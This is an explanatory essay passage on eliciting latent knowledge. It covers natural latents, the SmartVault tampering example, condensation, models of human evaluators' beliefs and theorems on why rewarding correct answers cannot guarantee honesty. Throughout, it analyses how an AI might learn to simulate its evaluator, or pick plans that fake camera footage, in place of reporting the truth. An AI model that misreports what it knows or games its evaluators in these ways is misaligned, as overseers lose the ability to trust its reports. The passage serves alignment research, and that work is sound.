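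Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors as entropy, which is average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a variable with a known value has none. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) for the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Λ is known. The theorem then becomes

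H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the other two are redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with Bayes net diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it in a few lines of algebra.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority but may not if the coin is nearly fair. After seeing the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first batch's majority.

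A rough check gives about the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. This happens with probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. Wentworth and Lorell use the same redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

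The second theorem is about translation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in its owner's model, and that both models give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

One direction follows from the first theorem, with Bob's latent as the mediator. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the theorem needs the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates, because otherwise a constant would qualify.

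In the SmartVault case, the human is Alice and the AI is Bob. If "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural latent over two observables, then the AI's latents determine whether it is true, even if none of them resembles a diamond. Another reader inferred, and Wentworth agreed, that the AI could gather evidence about observations nobody has made yet, and that people could in principle work out their own variable from the AI's latents without waiting for those observations.

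### Wentworth's sketch for the vault

In 2022, when the theory was less developed, Wentworth had described how the approach might apply to the vault. The idea was to treat the predictor as a probability distribution over footage and look for summaries that make most frames nearly independent of one another. The diamond's appearance belongs in such a summary because a tiny flaw visible in one frame should be visible in others. Its position and orientation also belong because they explain how small patches of the picture fit together.

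Suppose a screen showing a simulated diamond goes up halfway through the video. If the simulation lacks the flaw, a flaw in the early frames no longer helps predict the later ones, which indicates that the diamond in the later frames comes from a different source. The method depends on the fake being imperfect, as Wentworth's wording allows. If the screen replays genuine footage, the flaw carries over and the early frames predict the later ones as well as before.

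Wentworth saw a more basic obstacle, which was that an efficient predictor may never compute what happens behind the screen, because it only needs to predict the picture on the screen. In that case, the predictor contains no current fact about the diamond to read. Wentworth suggested that someone might still find out what happens there by running the predictor's model forward, using its general knowledge of how objects move. The mathematics also gave a single summary that mixed the wall, the lighting and the diamond together, and Wentworth did not yet know how to separate them.

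### Two cameras and a screen

The theorems show that the right function exists, but not that training will find it rather than the human simulator, which is also a function of the AI's state.

Redundancy creates a further difficulty. Suppose two cameras watch the pedestal and nobody tampers with them. Each image determines D, the human's variable for the diamond's presence, and D explains why the images agree, so D is natural. But anyone who sees either image and reasons soundly will also get D right. So the guarantee holds exactly where translation and good inference from the evidence give the same answer.

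The two maps could still differ if the inference were too hard for a person, for example if the footage settled the matter through a pattern in the pixels that nobody would notice. A translator would then outperform a simulation of an ordinary observer, but not ARC's more capable simulator, which does the best possible inference in the human's model.

We can add tampering to the example in two ways, keeping the probabilities from the small vault. Either each camera has its own screen, which goes up independently 1 per cent of the time, or one large screen blocks both cameras 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the errors in bits.

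| Setup | Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | the diamond is there | 0 | 0 |
| Separate screens | the diamond is there | 0 | 0.040 |
| One large screen | the diamond is there | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| One large screen | the cameras show a diamond | 0 | 0 |

With separate screens, if both images show a diamond, the probability that it is missing is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single camera. Any model that explains why the cameras agree must determine D to within about 0.08 bits.

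With one large screen, the images always match, so the second camera adds no information. The exactly natural latent is now "the cameras show a diamond", which is also the small-vault simulator's output when someone asks whether the diamond is there. The diamond's actual presence is only approximately natural. Under the theory, the two variables are almost the same, and any difference between them favours the appearance.

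### When the human and the AI expect different footage

The second theorem also assumes that the human and the AI give the same probabilities to the observables. This assumption fails in ARC's example of the harmless-looking property X, where the AI expects the diamond to look safe far more often than the human does. Their probabilities for the footage differ because the human is wrong about tampering, which is also why the human needs a translation.

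Approximate agreement isn't enough either. Wentworth and Lorell showed this in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), with a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is random and independent of the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind.

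The message is a natural latent containing a million bits for the agent who expects a copy, while the agent who expects noise has an empty natural latent because there is nothing to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Two models that are only 50 bits apart can therefore have natural latents that differ by a million bits, and a longer message would widen the gap.

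Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One gave the example of an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. Its result takes few bits to state but should change the concepts neuroscientists use. That seems right for people who learn the result, but it is less reassuring for the vault's owner, who lacks the AI's evidence about tampering.

Wentworth and Lorell consider several repairs, such as measuring closeness between models differently or defining natural latents by the true distribution instead of each agent's own. They also have a standard way to construct a latent by resampling, drawing a new value for each observable from its probabilities given the other observables. In the channel example, the two agents' resampled latents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction,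 but they call the bound mediocre, and it gets weaker as the number of observables grows. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, Wentworth says that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs does tolerate approximate agreement.

Another possible repair is to require that a latent stay natural when rare cases become common. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that a latent that stays natural whatever the proportions of a mixture is natural in each part of the mixture separately. For the vault, the parts could be ordinary days and days with a screen. If one screen blocks both cameras, D fails the requirement, because the images carry no information about the diamond on days with a screen. "The cameras show a diamond" passes, because both cameras always show one on those days. The repair therefore keeps the variable that the simulator reports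 instead of the one the owner cares about.

### What a small average error allows

Even when the human and the AI agree on the probabilities, an error of a few hundredths of a bit is an average over all scenes. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) warns in a footnote that "approximately determined" means only that little entropy remains, and that the phrase may not hold in other senses.

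Suppose that the camera misleads in 1 case in 1,000. The uncertainty that remains about D given the image is then at most

0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits.

By this measure, the image almost determines whether the diamond is there. But an AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage does not choose scenes at random. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 protects the diamond, 1 in 1,000 loses it and fakes the footage, and the rest lose it in plain view. Across all plans, the image leaves only about 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about D, but among the plans whose footage looks good, 10 out of 11 lose the diamond.

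A careful tester might notice the problem by comparing the error with D's starting uncertainty. Nearly every plan loses the diamond, so that uncertainty is only about 0.0015 bits, and a third of it remains once the image is known. This comparison would not always help, however, because an AI that prefers tampering as the more reliable way to get good footage will choose it however rare tampering plans are in the tester's sample.

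The tester could instead measure the errors only on the plans that the AI selects. In the example above, the camera always shows a diamond on those plans, so the image gives no information about D, and roughly 0.44 bits of uncertainty remain. D is no longer close to redundant, so the theorem no longer guarantees a useful translation.

Some error is also unavoidable. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip and a copy of its result, where the copy is replaced with a new random flip 1 per cent of the time. The flip and its copy still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable is certain to have the same value when computed from each alone. The same holds for the two cameras with separate screens.

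*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out the smallest possible errors for two cameras in opposite corners of a room, assuming that their measurements jointly follow a bell curve. If a latent explains everything the cameras have in common, each camera lacks some information about the latent that the other could supply. The smallest possible gap grows towards half a bit as the views become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. This gap shrinks sharply if the latent can leave a little of what the cameras share unexplained. The post concludes that an AI's version of a concept and a person's will each contain something the other lacks, and leaves open how large the difference is for the concepts people care about.

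The theory also has a looser form of redundancy that lets latents contain irrelevant noise. In 2026, after an earlier proof had failed, Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that whenever a loosely natural latent exists, a strictly natural one also exists, with a total error at most 1,771 times that of the loose one. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, and another proof shows that it can't be much below 2. Even with a factor of 96, an error of 0.02 bits could become almost 2 bits, which is more than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no variable such as D can contain.

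### Observables out of the tamperer's reach

The best reply to these problems is to choose different observables, since the theory doesn't require X₁ and X₂ to be camera images. They could be the weight on the pedestal and what a hand would feel there, neither of which changes when someone puts up a screen. If each of them determines whether the diamond is there, D is an exactly natural latent, and it remains one however common screens become.

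With this choice, the human and the AI need to agree only about weight and touch, so the human's false beliefs about transistors or camera software don't matter. No one has to install the sensors, either. If the AI's latents account for how weight and touch go together, they determine D, and people could read D from them before anything happens.

But the predictor outputs only footage, so someone would have to find its predictions about weight and touch in its internal state. That is another translation problem, though perhaps an easier one. A predictor trained only on footage may not represent these quantities at all, and a replica with the right weight and feel would pass both checks. A simulator that could read the predicted weight and touch would report correctly whether the diamond was there, just as a translator would. The better evidence makes the two maps agree more often, but it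 doesn't show which of them a reporter has learned.

Other human variables may have no suitable observables. The reader who suggested using the AI's latents in place of future observations noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. This is part of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, that people's goals refer to variables in their own models. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even where natural latents exist, it is still hard to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. Wentworth doesn't recommend applying the theory to language models yet. He wrote in the comments that anyone trying to do so directly is probably "very deeply confused".

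### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with many latent variables at once, so it is relevant to the step missing from Wentworth's sketch, which is separating the diamond from the wall and the lighting.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with several questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label mentions any of them. The aim is to keep the pile as small as possible. Notes on differential equations should have their own notebook, labelled for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Otherwise the clerk would carry the same material twice when a visitor asked about both.

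In the formal version, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are latents, each of which contributes to certain givens. For any set of givens, the score is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting each latent only for what it adds to the latents that contribute more widely. This total can't be lower than the entropy of those givens. If the two are equal for every set of givens, the condensation is perfect.

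*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones scores poorly on small sets of points, because describing the last point requires everything before it. A better model has one latent for the common shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster and one for the random position of each point.

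Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same givens must correspond. Any latent in one, combined with all the latents that contribute more widely, determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa. A more general result covers imperfect condensations, where information may leak between neighbouring latents. Eisenstat calls it the objectivity theorem in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is the special case with a single shared latent.

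Condensation has a form of redundancy too. In a perfect condensation, any one of the givens that a latent contributes to is enough to determine that latent. Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label also seems artificial to Demski, though the results depend on it.

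We can test the theory on the vault with three givens: two cameras behind one large screen, and a pressure plate that nobody can fool. One way to organise them makes "the diamond is there" the latent common to all three and adds a latent for the cameras alone, which records whether the screen is fooling them. Another makes "the cameras show a diamond" the common latent and adds a latent for the plate alone, which records whether the appearance is correct. The first wastes about 0.04 bits on questions about the cameras alone, and the second wastes about 0.04 bits on questions about the plate alone. Their scores are so close that the theory gives almost no reason to prefer one. A reporter that read the common latent from an AI's model might therefore be reporting whether the diamond is there or only whether the cameras show one.

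## Modelling the human's errors and removing them

A human simulator repeats people's mistakes, but someone who knows what those mistakes are can correct for them. Suppose an owner praises a scene because the diamond looks safe, although a thief has taken it. The praise is wrong about this scene, but it still shows how much the owner values a safe diamond. To learn this from the praise, a training procedure has to separate the owner's concepts from the owner's beliefs about the particular scene.

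Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a theory. In their setting, people rate what an AI does instead of supplying answers, and training has to infer their values from the ratings. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People who judged it from video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré would count this approval in favour of grasping, because the judges thought they saw the hand grasp the ball.

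### Features and beliefs about features

In this theory, a person judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The theory uses the following quantities:

- λ(ξ), the true strength of each feature in a course of events ξ
- ε(o), the strength that the person believes each feature to have after seeing the observation o
- R, how much the person values each feature

Multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results gives

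true value of ξ = λ(ξ) · R

rating of o = ε(o) · R.

Lang and Forré call λ the person's ontology, although it gives the correct strengths, which the person may be unable to work out. In the vault example, λ would be the direct translator and ε the human simulator. Lang and Forré at first assume that the training procedure has both, and ask when the ratings are enough to determine the true values.

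One of the paper's examples is a reviewer who rates computer code. The example has four features, but two are enough to show the idea: whether a program has a security flaw, and whether it works. Suppose the reviewer values a flaw at −5 and working code at 2, and rates two programs.

| Program | True features (flaw, works) | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a hidden flaw | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
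| B, with an obvious flaw | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −3 |

If training treated the first rating as correct, the AI would learn that programs like A are worth 2, when they are worth −3. A procedure that accounts for the flaw the reviewer missed can attribute the 2 to working code. But program A's rating gives no information about the value of a flaw, because the reviewer didn't see one. A value of +5 fits the rating as well as −5 does, and an AI that learned +5 would add flaws on purpose. The reviewer rated program B −3, believing that it works and has a flaw, so a flaw must be worth −3 − 2 = −5. Program A is therefore worth 1 × (−5) + 1 × 2 = −3.

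Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean whatever the ratings leave undetermined. If a set of values R′ gives every observation a rating of zero, adding R′ to the person's real values changes none of the ratings, but it can change the true value of a course of events. The ambiguity consists of all such changes. With program A alone, R′ = (1, 0) gives a rating of zero, so the value of a flaw could be anything.

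The ambiguity disappears if the true features of each possible course of events are a weighted sum of features that the person believes are present in some observations. Here λ(A) = ε(B), so the two programs are enough. Some prior knowledge of the values can make up for missing observations. For example, if the procedure were given the fact that a reviewer dislikes a flaw exactly as much as they like working code, it would need only program A.

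The person's beliefs therefore have to be varied, but they don't have to be accurate. If the reviewer wrongly suspected a flaw in a sound program and rated it −3, the rating would be as informative as the one for program B. An owner who never suspects tampering never reveals how bad tampering would be. A single slip of the screen in view of the camera, or a single false alarm, would be enough to find out.

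All of this depends on knowing ε, which we can't infer from the ratings alone. If we reverse the sign of every belief and every value, all the ratings stay the same. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) describes Stuart Armstrong's more general result that human behaviour doesn't determine human values. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a simple explanation can have exactly the wrong values. Any method that removes human errors therefore needs another source of information about them.

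### Leaving the translation implicit

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down λ and ε for a real person. They show that a second model can replace the person's if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the person's model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. It can reproduce these combinations whenever some linear function translates its features into the person's, as long as the same function is right for both the true features and the believed ones. Nobody has to find this function, as long as it exists.

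Their proposal is to use the internal activations of a capable AI model as the features:

1. Have the AI process each observation as the person would understand it, and record its activations.
2. Find weights that predict the person's ratings from these activations.
3. Have the AI process the full course of events with its own understanding, and apply the same weights.

Suppose the AI has two units, neither of which stands for a flaw. The first holds "works" plus "flaw", and the second holds "works" minus "flaw". The reviewer's understanding of the programs gives activations of (1, 1) for program A and (2, 0) for program B. Weights of −1.5 and 3.5 reproduce the ratings of 2 for A and −3 for B. The AI's own understanding of program A also gives (2, 0), so the weights give it the correct value of −3 without anyone having to tell the AI what a flaw is.

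Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's activations linearly to features that people can interpret, as evidence that linear translations exist. But their theorems require an exact translation, and they leave an approximate version to future work. The AI also has to be capable enough to represent everything the person cares about. If the person cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, for instance, the AI must be able to tell.

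They consider step 1 the most speculative part and suggest several ways to carry it out. In the simplest case, the observation leaves out information that nobody could recover, so the AI can process the observation as it is. But the AI and the person may believe different things even with the same evidence. An owner who underestimates tampering may be 99 per cent sure that the diamond is there when the AI is only 67 per cent sure. Treating the owner's rating as if it were based on the AI's weaker belief would overstate the diamond's value by about half.

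Another suggestion is to add a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". This may change what the AI writes without changing what it represents. Lang and Forré cite work in which a model's activations still indicated whether a statement was true when the model's output was false. If the prompt doesn't change the representation in the code example, the AI would represent both programs as (2, 0). The best fit to ratings of 2 and −3 would then give both a value of −0.5, making flaws look much less harmful than they are. The last suggestion, using an earlier, less capable version of the AI, works only if that version happens to miss the same things as the person.

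### Extrapolating to a better judge

Several entries in the contest held by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a series of judges instead of a model of one person's beliefs. The nth judge, H(n), is more careful than the one before, or has had more time for scientific inquiry, so the judgements eventually become correct. Training uses answers from H(1) to H(N), in the hope that the reporter learns the truth on which the judges converge.

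ARC objects that the reporter may learn some later judge H(M) instead. Training doesn't favour the translator if simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, and H(M) may still miss some kinds of tampering. For example, suppose the training judges check up to 20 of the camera software's hundred weaknesses. A reporter that learns to check all hundred is much better than every judge it learned from, but it still misses the transistor attack. Some later judge would discover the transistor fault through physics research, but the training judges' answers don't reflect it.

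One reply is to label each training answer with the number n of its judge. A reporter that always answers like H(M) then does badly, because it doesn't repeat the earlier judges' mistakes. Training favours a reporter that takes n as an input and answers like H(n), and people could then ask it for the answer at an enormous n.

ARC expects this to fail as well, because the simplest way to fit the labelled answers is probably to model the process that produced them. A reporter that does this would behave badly for any n that the process could never produce. If the judges are numbered from 1 to 20 and n is one million, the most likely explanation is a typing error, and the reporter would answer as if there had been one.

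*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, labels each training prompt with an ordinary-language description of the evaluator whose standards determine the target answer or the reward. When people use the finished model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator who never appeared in training. The hope is that the model connects each evaluator's errors with that evaluator's description and leaves those errors out when the prompt describes the ideal evaluator instead.

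The method has been tested on two tasks, and on average it did better than training without labels in both. In the first, a language model checks a user's answer to an addition problem. The label gives the evaluator's suggestibility, from 33 to 100 per cent in training and 0 when people use the model. Rejecting a wrong answer always earns a reward of 1, while accepting it earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the suggestibility. In the second, a model writes about political questions for evaluators who range from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. For a progressive evaluator, the training data pair progressive positions with strong responses and conservative positions with weak ones. For a conservative evaluator, the pairing is reversed. After training, the label specifies an unbiased response.

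Labels of this kind answer ARC's first objection in the same way as numbers do, since no single judge fits all the training data. They also improve on numbers, because a language model already has some idea of what an unbiased or strict evaluator would want. But the second objection still applies to them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* concedes that a model may use the label only as a clue to which real evaluator produced the feedback, and may therefore discount a description that fits none of them. The paper argues, with stated uncertainty, that the model will probably rely on the label to some extent, because even a little extra information about the evaluator is useful in training.

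Neither task is a strong test of the objection. In the addition task, accepting a wrong answer earns less reward than rejecting it whenever the judge's suggestibility is below about 67 per cent, so half the training judges already reward honesty. In the political task, some training judge has already asked for a strong response to each position, and the model only has to combine them. The vault would require an answer that none of the judges could have given. The model could take a label such as "an evaluator who knows what happened behind the screen" to mean a careful person with a second camera.

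The labels have a clear advantage for the vault, because an owner can truthfully describe a set of ratings as "based on camera footage alone" without knowing any of the camera's weaknesses. Describing how people give feedback is often easier than giving correct feedback, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* argues. Lang and Forré suggest a prompt that works similarly during training, but they then remove it rather than replace it with a description of an ideal judge. This avoids ARC's second objection, because the AI never has to imagine a judge who doesn't exist. But their method depends on the prompt changing the AI's activations in the right way.

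### Which errors a faithful map should keep

All these methods assume that some correct answer remains once the errors are removed. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks when this is true. People care about the state of the world, not just their estimate of it. For example, they want other people, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not merely look happy. But "happy" is a variable in a human's model, and that model may be wrong. An AI that uses the human's model will predict badly, but the human's variables may not be defined in a better one. The pointers problem is to identify which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to those variables, if any do.

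The answer is simplest when the human has only drawn a wrong conclusion, as when a screen hides a theft. The human's own model separates whether the diamond is there from whether the owner thinks it is, and the owner would accept the correction on entering the vault. A correct translation exists, and it should drop the error. In Wentworth's example of what can happen if the error is kept, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down the worlds where pictures of mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the killing in other worlds. The AI may conclude that people prefer that genocide stay out of the news.

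A wrong probability should also be removed, but it is less clear what should replace it. If the AI doesn't know where the diamond is, the translator's answer depends on the AI's own estimate, and the owner may wonder why that estimate deserves more trust than their own. Demski replies that people can have good reasons to trust another's judgement over their own, even about their own concepts. For example, a patient might reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own.

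Demski therefore proposes a test that uses the human's own standards. The AI's estimate should be correlated, according to the human's beliefs, with the true value of the variable. Matching the human's estimate should not be enough, because an AI could achieve that by deception. The test lets the owner rely on evidence about how the AI works, which may be available even when evidence about a particular theft is not. But Demski adds that the correlation must be robust. In the small vault, the human simulator's answer about the diamond has a correlation of 0.99 with the truth on ordinary days, but the owner needs a reason to expect the correlation to hold when an AI is choosing the actions. Such a reason is as hard to find here as in the earlier approaches.

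When the human believes a wrong causal law, it is less clear what counts as a correct translation, because the law may be part of what gives the concept its meaning. In the case of the transistor fault, for example, the translator must either correct the owner's law or broaden the meaning of "tampering".

Demski gives a more difficult example. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with the second theory might represent each problem and the links between them but have no variable for depression. It could calculate one from the number of problems, their severity or the strength of the links. These measures would agree about people who have all the problems or none, but could disagree about many others. So a correct translation exists for the clear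 cases, but for the rest someone has to choose which measure to use.

Wentworth frames the problem as finding which things correspond, while Demski thinks that looking for the most faithful translation is almost right. If no good translation exists, the AI should recognise this rather than settle for the best one available. It also shouldn't go back to the human's flawed model or aim to convince people that it has cured depression.

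### Variables that refer to nothing

The last kind of error is a variable with no counterpart in the world, such as a ghost. Some questions about such a variable still have correct answers. If the human's model allows for a house without ghosts, the correct answer to "Is there a ghost in the house?" is "no". But "Is my grandfather's ghost happy?" has no correct answer if there is no ghost. A human simulator would still answer it, because a believer would infer an answer from evidence such as creaking stairs.

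Phlogiston shows that a translation can work for some questions about a variable and fail for others. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released this substance, and that a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could absorb no more of it. We can translate the question "Can this air absorb more phlogiston?" into a question about whether enough oxygen is left for burning. The question "How much does phlogiston weigh?" has no translation. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, someone answering questions like these can either keep translating what they know into the questioner's terms or redirect the questions to things that exist. Redirecting is more accurate, but the questioner may first need a long explanation of what those things are.

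Correcting a false belief may also leave people unsure what they want. Demski imagines a society where people's main stated reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives is to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep these values, give them up and live for pleasure, beauty and dancing, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and an AI couldn't determine which reaction was right even from a perfect model of the physical world.

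### The ideal judge and the world

This suggests that human judgement, suitably improved, defines what a concept means. On this view, the diamond is in the vault if a person with enough evidence, time and understanding would say that it is. A direct translator is then a simulator of an ideal judge, the limit of the series H(n). Demski lists several ways to define such a judge, such as by the outcome of a debate between AIs that a human decides, or by what people would think if they were smarter and knew more. This view can deal with ghosts, since the ideal judge can decide what believers should care about instead. But if a theft left no evidence that any inquiry could find, the ideal judge would wrongly say the diamond is safe. We could give the judge the position of every atom, but explaining what the positions mean would require a translator.

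On the opposing view, the world defines the concept. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and that we can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern, and everyone could be wrong about whether a particular object fits it. This view gives the right answer about the undetectable theft but no answer about the ghost's happiness. It also leaves too many candidate meanings for "tampering", since both "a screen is up" and "the image no longer reflects what is in the room" describe something real.

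I think neither view works alone, but they can be combined, because what a concept covers is a separate question from whether it applies in a given case. People can answer the first question, and the AI can use its model to answer the second. An owner who hears about the transistor fault can decide that it counts as tampering without looking at any footage, so a thief with a screen can't interfere with that decision. The AI then uses its model to determine whether the fault occurred. A slanted explanation of the fault could still mislead the owner, and Demski warns that an AI uncertain about human values may have an incentive to manipulate them. This approach therefore still requires an honest account, in terms the owner understands, of at least the part of the AI's model that the owner is asked to judge.

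## What training on answers cannot guarantee

If people decide what a concept covers and the AI decides whether it applies, the AI still has to answer honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Korbinian Friedl and colleagues prove that the obvious training method, rewarding correct answers, cannot guarantee honesty, even if people never reward a wrong answer.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

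One of their examples is an AI that judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels code snippets, and training rewards the AI for giving the same labels. People then want to use the AI on adversarial snippets, which contain faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues describe such cases with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that also has decision variables, which an agent sets, and utility variables, which measure how well the agent has done. The code example needs four variables:

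- Y, whether the snippet is correct
- D, the AI's answer
- E, the engineer's verdict
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise

An arrow into D marks information that the AI has, and an arrow into E marks information that the engineer has. If a snippet is easy, the engineer can see whether it is correct, so an arrow runs from Y to E. That arrow is missing for an adversarial snippet, and E is the engineer's best guess from other evidence.

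An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable in the AI's own model, given what the AI can see. An honest answer can be untruthful because the evidence is misleading or because the model is false. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will sometimes honestly repeat a wrong call. Another referee, who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, will honestly overrule calls that are always right.

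Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which an AI's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The AI must have evidence that determines Y with certainty, so that it can be wrong about Y only if its model is false. It must also be capable enough, meaning that its reward stays close to the best possible even when the probabilities in its environment change.

The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent can do this well only if it has learned an accurate causal model of its environment. If the agent's reward is always within δ of the best possible, each probability in its model is off by at most a constant times δ. These errors add up over all the variables that influence Y, but the total is still proportional to δ. In the true model, the real value of Y has probability 1 given the evidence. If δ is small enough to keep the total error below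 one half, the real value is also the most probable one in the AI's model.

The result holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, as long as the best policy depends on the probabilities and the answer doesn't change anything else that affects the reward. The demand for certainty is the hardest to meet in the SmartVault. A predictor that sees only the start of a robbery may be unable to tell how it ends, so an honest report could still be false. Rewarding true answers would favour honesty even then, because the AI expects its best guess to earn the most reward, but only if the evaluator always finds out the truth.

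### Labels with predictable mistakes

Suppose instead that the engineer sometimes gets a label wrong. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which the AI can't predict, from learnable ones. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI can see, the engineer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

The AI might always recognise a certain kind of fault that the engineer sometimes misses. If the engineer carelessly labels 10 per cent of the snippets with this fault as correct, the AI scores best by calling every snippet with the fault incorrect, which matches the label 90 per cent of the time. The same is true if the engineer misses the fault 40 per cent of the time. But if the engineer misses it 60 per cent of the time, the AI scores higher by calling the snippets correct, even though its own model represents the fault.

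Theorem 5.1 generalises this case. If the training labels contain even one kind of learnable mistake, every agent that gets the most reward possible under all circumstances is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be a committee or a computer program. In the proof, the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the best policy gives the evaluator's probable verdict. A fully capable agent also has an accurate model, and when the evaluator makes the learnable mistake, that verdict isn't the most probable truth according to the model.

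The threshold is one half because the AI in this theory gives a single answer. If it reported probabilities instead, and training scored them against the labels with a standard rule that rewards accurate forecasts, smaller biases would matter too. For a fault that the engineer misses 40 per cent of the time, the AI would score best by reporting a 60 per cent chance that the code is incorrect, even though it is certain that the code is incorrect.

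In the small vault, the owner's label is wrong whenever a screen is up and the diamond is gone. An AI that sees both x and k can predict this mistake perfectly. If such days stay in the training data with the owner's labels, the human simulator matches every label on the question about the diamond, while the direct translator misses one in 200. A penalty on computation could outweigh this small difference if simulation takes enough extra computation. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents that maximise the reward from the labels.

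The formal version also assumes that the evaluator reasons with the correct model of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of evidence, so all its mistakes are inference errors. An evaluator that also had model errors would probably make more mistakes that an AI could learn.

### Correct labels leave the choice open

The developers could respond by using only snippets that the engineer is sure to judge correctly. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training conditions but would make some in others. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that it could produce any of them, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

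The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. During training the two answers are always the same, so exactly the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions also gets full marks for the first goal in training, so an indifferent strategy might select it. That agent gives the wrong answer on an adversarial snippet that the engineer would misjudge. Adding harder snippets to the training set narrows the range of conditions in which this can happen, but the theorem still applies if the evaluator would err in even one condition.

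The assumption of indifference already contains much of the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is a precise version of ARC's 2021 observation that both reporters get the same training score wherever the human judges correctly. It gives no probability that training will produce the simulator, and an honest agent is equally consistent with its assumptions.

Economists have long known how to get people to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI in use gets no such reward for each honest answer. Training therefore has to produce honesty that lasts without those rewards.

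### Which proposals the theorems cover

Under the formal definition, a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. A strategy can meet this definition even though any real training procedure tends towards some solutions more than others, and may always give the same one from a fixed starting point. A tendency towards honesty would therefore be enough to escape Theorem 5.2 if the developers knew of it, but otherwise it gives no guarantee.

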